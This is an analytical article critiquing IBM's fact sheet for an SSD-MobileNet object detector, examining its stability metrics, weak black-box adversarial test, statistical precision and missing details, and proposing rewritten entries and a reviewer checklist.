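The stability scores treat the detector's output on the clean image as correct. If the detector reports a dog that isn't there and then drops it when the image is blurred, its stability score falls even though its output has improved. A detector that never returns a box has perfect detection stability. Dooley and colleagues also used clean output as the reference for face detectors, but their photographs had no labelled boxes. IBM's images came from COCO, which includes labelled boxes.

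In IBM's example, the detector labels two boxes "person" and "teddy bear" on the clean photograph. On the corrupted version, it labels the teddy bear "dog". Detection stability is 1 because there are still two boxes, and bounding box stability is 0.94 because they cover almost the same area. Only set stability drops sharply, to 0.33, because the two outputs share one of three distinct labels.

False boxes can also hide missed detections. Suppose a photograph shows five people and the detector finds them all. An attack then removes four of those boxes and adds four false ones labelled "kite". The image still has five boxes and at least one "person" label, so it counts as stable on both scores in the attack test. A comparison with the correct boxes would show four misses and four false alarms.

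Bounding box stability also pools the area of all the boxes, so losing a small one barely lowers the score. If a person fills 200 × 300 pixels and a ball next to them fills 20 × 20, losing the ball lowers the score only to 60,000/60,400, or 0.99. When the detector finds nothing in either image, the formulas for set and box stability give 0/0, and IBM has no rule for this case. IBM also doesn't state the confidence threshold for these tests. If it was the default of 0.7, a box whose confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.69 counted as lost.

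Stability can be useful when there are no labels. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) switched off random features inside a detector, paired the original boxes one to one with the new ones, and measured how far they moved. Their score tracked mAP closely (R² above 0.94). But they needed 450 labelled sets of images to turn it into an estimate of mAP, and for vehicles the estimate was still off by 0.9 to 4.8 points, depending on the data set. IBM neither matched individual boxes nor calibrated its scores against mAP.

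*AlertTrap* (2021), a study of cameras in insect traps, scored a similar detector against labels. Under blur, the AP of an SSD with MobileNetV1 fell by as much as 0.6 (on a scale of 0 to 1), at the most extreme of three IoU thresholds. YOLOv4-tiny's scores varied by no more than about 0.2 at any threshold. Someone choosing between the two detectors can use that result, whereas stability scores would not show which finds more insects.

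### An attack that is mostly random noise

IBM didn't compare its attack with random noise of the same size, and the comparison matters a great deal for an attack this weak. The detector's input has 300 × 300 × 3 = 270,000 values, and 15 samples contain very little information about so many. If the true gradient is spread evenly over them, the share of values that the attack moves in the damaging direction is at best about

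Φ(√(15/270,000)) = Φ(0.0075) = 50.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would get 50%. The attack therefore moves 50.3% of the values the right way and 49.7% the wrong way, and to a first approximation it raises the loss by only 0.6% as much as a step along the exact gradient would. It should still do slightly more damage than pure noise, but most of the harm may come from the noise.

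IBM's corruption test supports the same conclusion. The mildest Gaussian noise in the standard software has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels, the same average size as the attack's second-smallest budget. That noise alone lowered stability to about 50%. But the two tests define stability differently, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't show how much the attack did beyond random noise. To measure that, IBM would have had to test random noise using the attack test's scoring.

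Other black-box attackers use far more queries. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) allowed 4,000 per image. IBM attributes its single step to time constraints, but it reports that the detector takes 30 milliseconds per image. At that speed, testing 100 images at five budgets takes less than four minutes with 15 queries per image at each budget, and about 17 hours with 4,000.

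IBM also says that "non-differentiable" components of the model prevented a white-box test. Removing duplicate boxes is non-differentiable, but an attacker doesn't need a gradient through that step. The training loss uses the raw class scores and box offsets from before it, and must have a gradient because the detector was trained with it. In July 2019, *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* reported 20-step white-box attacks on both parts of SSD's loss. IBM's packaged model may have made the raw outputs hard to access, which would be a reason to delay the test but doesn't make it impossible.

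### How precise the figures are

If half the images in a test are stable, the 95% interval around that result is about

± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n)

where n is the number of images. This gives about 10 percentage points for 100 images, 3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for all 5,000 COCO validation images. IBM's "50%" could therefore be anything from 40% to 60%. The formula is for proportions, such as detection stability. Set and box stability are averages of values between 0 and 1, and their intervals are at most about as wide.

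The formula also assumes a random sample. IBM describes its 100 images for the corruption test as "class-distinct" without defining the term. The term can't mean that each image represents a different class, since COCO has only 80 classes.

Comparing two conditions on the same images requires a different calculation. Suppose the detector fails on 50 of 100 images under attack and on 45 under random noise. If 20 images fail only under attack and 15 only under noise, the difference is 5 points, with a standard error of √(20 + 15 − 5²/100), or 5.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +17, so this test couldn't show that the attack was worse than noise.

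For recall and precision at a fixed threshold, a tester can use a Wilson interval, a version of the formula that also works near 0% and 100%. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) does this, counting each real object as a trial for recall and each detection as a trial for precision. This treats every apple as independent, but apples in the same badly lit photograph are not, so the true interval is probably wider.

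mAP isn't a proportion, so the tester needs another method, usually the bootstrap. With 1,000 test images, the tester draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images turn up several times and about 37% not at all. The tester calculates mAP on this resample and repeats the procedure, for example 1,000 times, as *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends. The 25th lowest and 25th highest results mark the ends of a 95% interval, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) calls the percentile interval. The detector has to run only once, because the tester can reuse the saved boxes.

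The tester should resample whole images rather than single boxes, as *Heatmap Guided Query Transformers for Robust Astrocyte Detection across Immunostains and Resolutions* (2025) does for cells under a microscope. Objects with the same lighting and blur then stay together. For video, the tester should resample whole recordings.

*Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022) drew 1,500 images from COCO's validation set 100 times and found that the detectors' mAP ranges overlapped. The paper infers that their ranking could flip by chance. That probably overstates the problem, because samples of 1,500 vary about 1.8 times as much as samples of 5,000, and an easy sample raises every detector's score. It would be better to score both detectors on the same resample each time and record the difference in mAP. The same method gives an interval for the drop in mAP from clean to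 corrupted images.

Rare classes make mAP especially unstable. COCO's validation images have an average of 7.2 labelled objects, so 100 images contain about 720, or nine for each of the 80 classes. But many of those objects are people, and some classes are so rare that all 5,000 images contain only nine toasters. Every class has equal weight in mAP, so if a test contains one toaster, detecting or missing it can change that class's AP from 0 to 100 and move mAP by 1.25 points. In a bootstrap, a class that appears in only one image is missing from 37% of the resamples. A report should therefore give the number of objects per class, and perhaps a second mAP without the rarest classes.

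Scores also vary between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.15 points across three runs on COCO. Scores vary much more with small data sets. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs averaged 28% of the score, and on images of lacrosse the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. Anyone who downloads IBM's weights gets the same model, but a developer who retrains it on a few hundred site photographs should train it at least three times and report every score. The noise in a corruption test and the samples in an attack are also random, so both tests should be repeated with new random seeds.

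### The entries rewritten

The entries below use only published figures. Where no figure exists, they describe the test to run.

IBM's list of conditions needs the most rewriting. "Good resolution" is misleading for a detector that shrinks every image before processing it. IBM's example of an unfamiliar object is a truck shown to a detector trained on cars, but "truck" is one of COCO's 80 classes. A better entry would be:

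> The detector shrinks every image to 300 × 300 pixels, so an object 32 pixels wide in a photograph 640 pixels wide becomes 15 pixels wide. We expect many misses at that size but have not measured them. We also have no results for low light. The default threshold is 0.7, and we have not measured misses or false alarms at it. A test on COCO's validation images should measure recall and false alarms at 0.7 by object size, visible share of the object and image brightness.

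Size comes first in that test because 41% of COCO's objects are small and only 24% are large, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). A related result for hidden objects comes from *Mobile Video Object Detection with Temporally-Aware Feature Maps* (2017), where an SSD with MobileNet scored 43.0, 33.8 and 24.6 mAP in three tests with artificial occlusions. Those tests used videos rather than COCO photographs, so the figures support a warning about hidden objects but shouldn't be listed in the entry as this model's performance.

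The corruption entry can keep IBM's result if it explains what the result measures:

> We applied standard corruptions to 100 COCO images. At the mildest severity, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise and glass, defocus and zoom blur lowered the stability of the output to about 50% (roughly 40–60%, given the sample size). Stability here measures change from the clean output, not accuracy. We still need to measure mAP on all 5,000 COCO validation images under fifteen corruptions at five severities, and to report misses and false alarms at 0.7, a bootstrap interval for each score, and the mean score under corruption (mPC).

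At 30 milliseconds per image, the detector would process all 375,000 corrupted images in just over three hours. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* is a good example to follow for the graph because it plots both mAP@50 and the stricter COCO average against severity.

For domain shift, IBM's sentence needs only a plan:

> We have not tested these weights under domain shift. The test to run would use *COCO-O* and report the clean score, the score for each of its six domains, and misses and false alarms at 0.7. An SSD with a VGG-16 backbone fell from 29.5 on COCO to 13.6 on COCO-O, but we do not know whether this detector would lose as much.

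A maker with more time could add the two test sets in *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022). On one, COCO_OI, detections on background far outnumbered other errors, while on COCO the main error types were about equally common. Some of these "background" detections may be of real objects that nobody labelled, so the tester should check a sample by eye.

The entry for small perturbations has to prevent readers from taking a weak attack for a worst case:

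> We ran a one-step black-box attack on 100 COCO images, with the gradient estimated from 15 samples and ℓ∞ budgets of 10 to 50 grey levels. The output became less stable as the budget rose. We did not compare the attack with random noise. We expect a white-box attack to make this detector miss nearly everything. We still need to run white-box attacks of at least 20 steps on the class and position losses, at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, with random noise of the same size as a control.

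That expectation is based on results from other SSDs. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), an undefended SSD with VGG-16 fell from 42.0 mAP@50 on COCO to 0.4 under the class attack and 1.8 under the position attack. The attack budget was 8 grey levels, smaller than any IBM tried. The standard SSD of Lébé and colleagues also lost most of its score at small budgets. Neither SSD used MobileNet, so "expect" is the right word until someone runs the test.

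IBM's fact sheet has no results for printed patches, but *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) reports some for a similar detector. The team designed patches to make detectors report objects that aren't there, and volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places with their phones. One of the targets was a COCO-trained SSD with MobileNet from the same TensorFlow project as IBM's, though the paper doesn't specify the version of MobileNet.

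> We have not tested patches on these weights. In published tests of a similar detector, patches 10 inches across, designed with white-box access, caused a false detection in 20% of 331 photographs at a threshold of 0.3. The rate was 14% where the patch filled less than 10% of the image and 63% in the 22 photographs where it filled 10–20%. We still need to test the same patches at our threshold of 0.7, with plain patches as a control, and to test patches designed to hide people.

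The control matters because Braunegg and colleagues noticed that round patches often produced "doughnut" and square ones "kite" when pasted into images, so a plain coloured disc might fool the detector too. The patches did much better when pasted in (70%) than when printed, although the pasted ones filled more of the image on average. The attack produced the intended object in only 6% of the printed trials.

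IBM's list of untested attacks is worth keeping and extending:

> We have not tested attacks that target one class, make the detector report objects that aren't there, or slow it down. We have also not tested video or combinations of conditions, such as small objects at night. Nobody has certified this model against any attack.

The last entry identifies the model. IBM's fact sheet has no version or date. Ecosyste.ms's copy of IBM's installation notes lists two detectors in the same repository, the SSD and a Faster R-CNN. The code also changed after 2020; RepositoryStats' *IBM / MAX-Object-Detector* dates the last change to about 2022.

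> This is version 2 of the fact sheet, dated [date]. It covers the file ssd_mobilenet_v1.tar.gz, release 1.0.2, checksum [to be added]. It does not cover the Faster R-CNN in the same repository. The detector's clean performance is 21 mAP on a subset of COCO's validation images. We have no record of the subset's size, the IoU rule or the release used for the earlier tests, so all results need repeating on this file.

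The archive page *TF/TFLite SSD-MobileNet models (used in MLPerf Inference)* (2019) has everything an archive entry needs: a version number, a publication date and a checksum for each file. But it omits the IoU rule and image list behind its accuracy figure. These omissions matter because OpenVINO lists 23.3 for its *ssd_mobilenet_v1_coco*, a model with the same name and backbone. The two figures are close enough to suggest that both are the strict COCO average, but a robustness test that took its baseline from one source and its final score from the other would include a two-point error unrelated to image degradation.

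### A reviewer's checklist

| Question for the reviewer | Fault in IBM's fact sheet |
|---|---|
| Is there a weights file, version and date? | A link to the weights but no version or date, and two detectors in one repository |
| Does the clean score come with its IoU rule and test images? | "21 mAP" on an undefined subset of COCO |
| Can a buyer measure each condition? | "Good resolution and lighting" |
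| Do the examples fit this model? | A truck as an unfamiliar object, though COCO includes trucks |
| Did the tester compare the output with correct boxes? | Stability scores use only the detector's own clean output |
| Are misses and false alarms separate? | Invented boxes can mask lost ones |
| Does each score have one definition throughout? | Two definitions each of detection stability and set stability |
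| Does every result have a confidence threshold? | No threshold given for the stability tests |
| Are there enough images, and an interval? | 100 images and no intervals |
| Can the reader get exact numbers? | Attack results only in a graph |
| Did the attack use the weights and many steps? | One black-box step with 15 samples |
| Did the tester try random noise of the same size? | No such control |
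| Do the budgets start low enough? | Smallest budget of 10, though another SSD fails almost completely at 8 |
| Did the tester try printed patches? | No results for them |
| Does each untested entry name the test to run? | "No domain shift evaluation occurred", with no plan |
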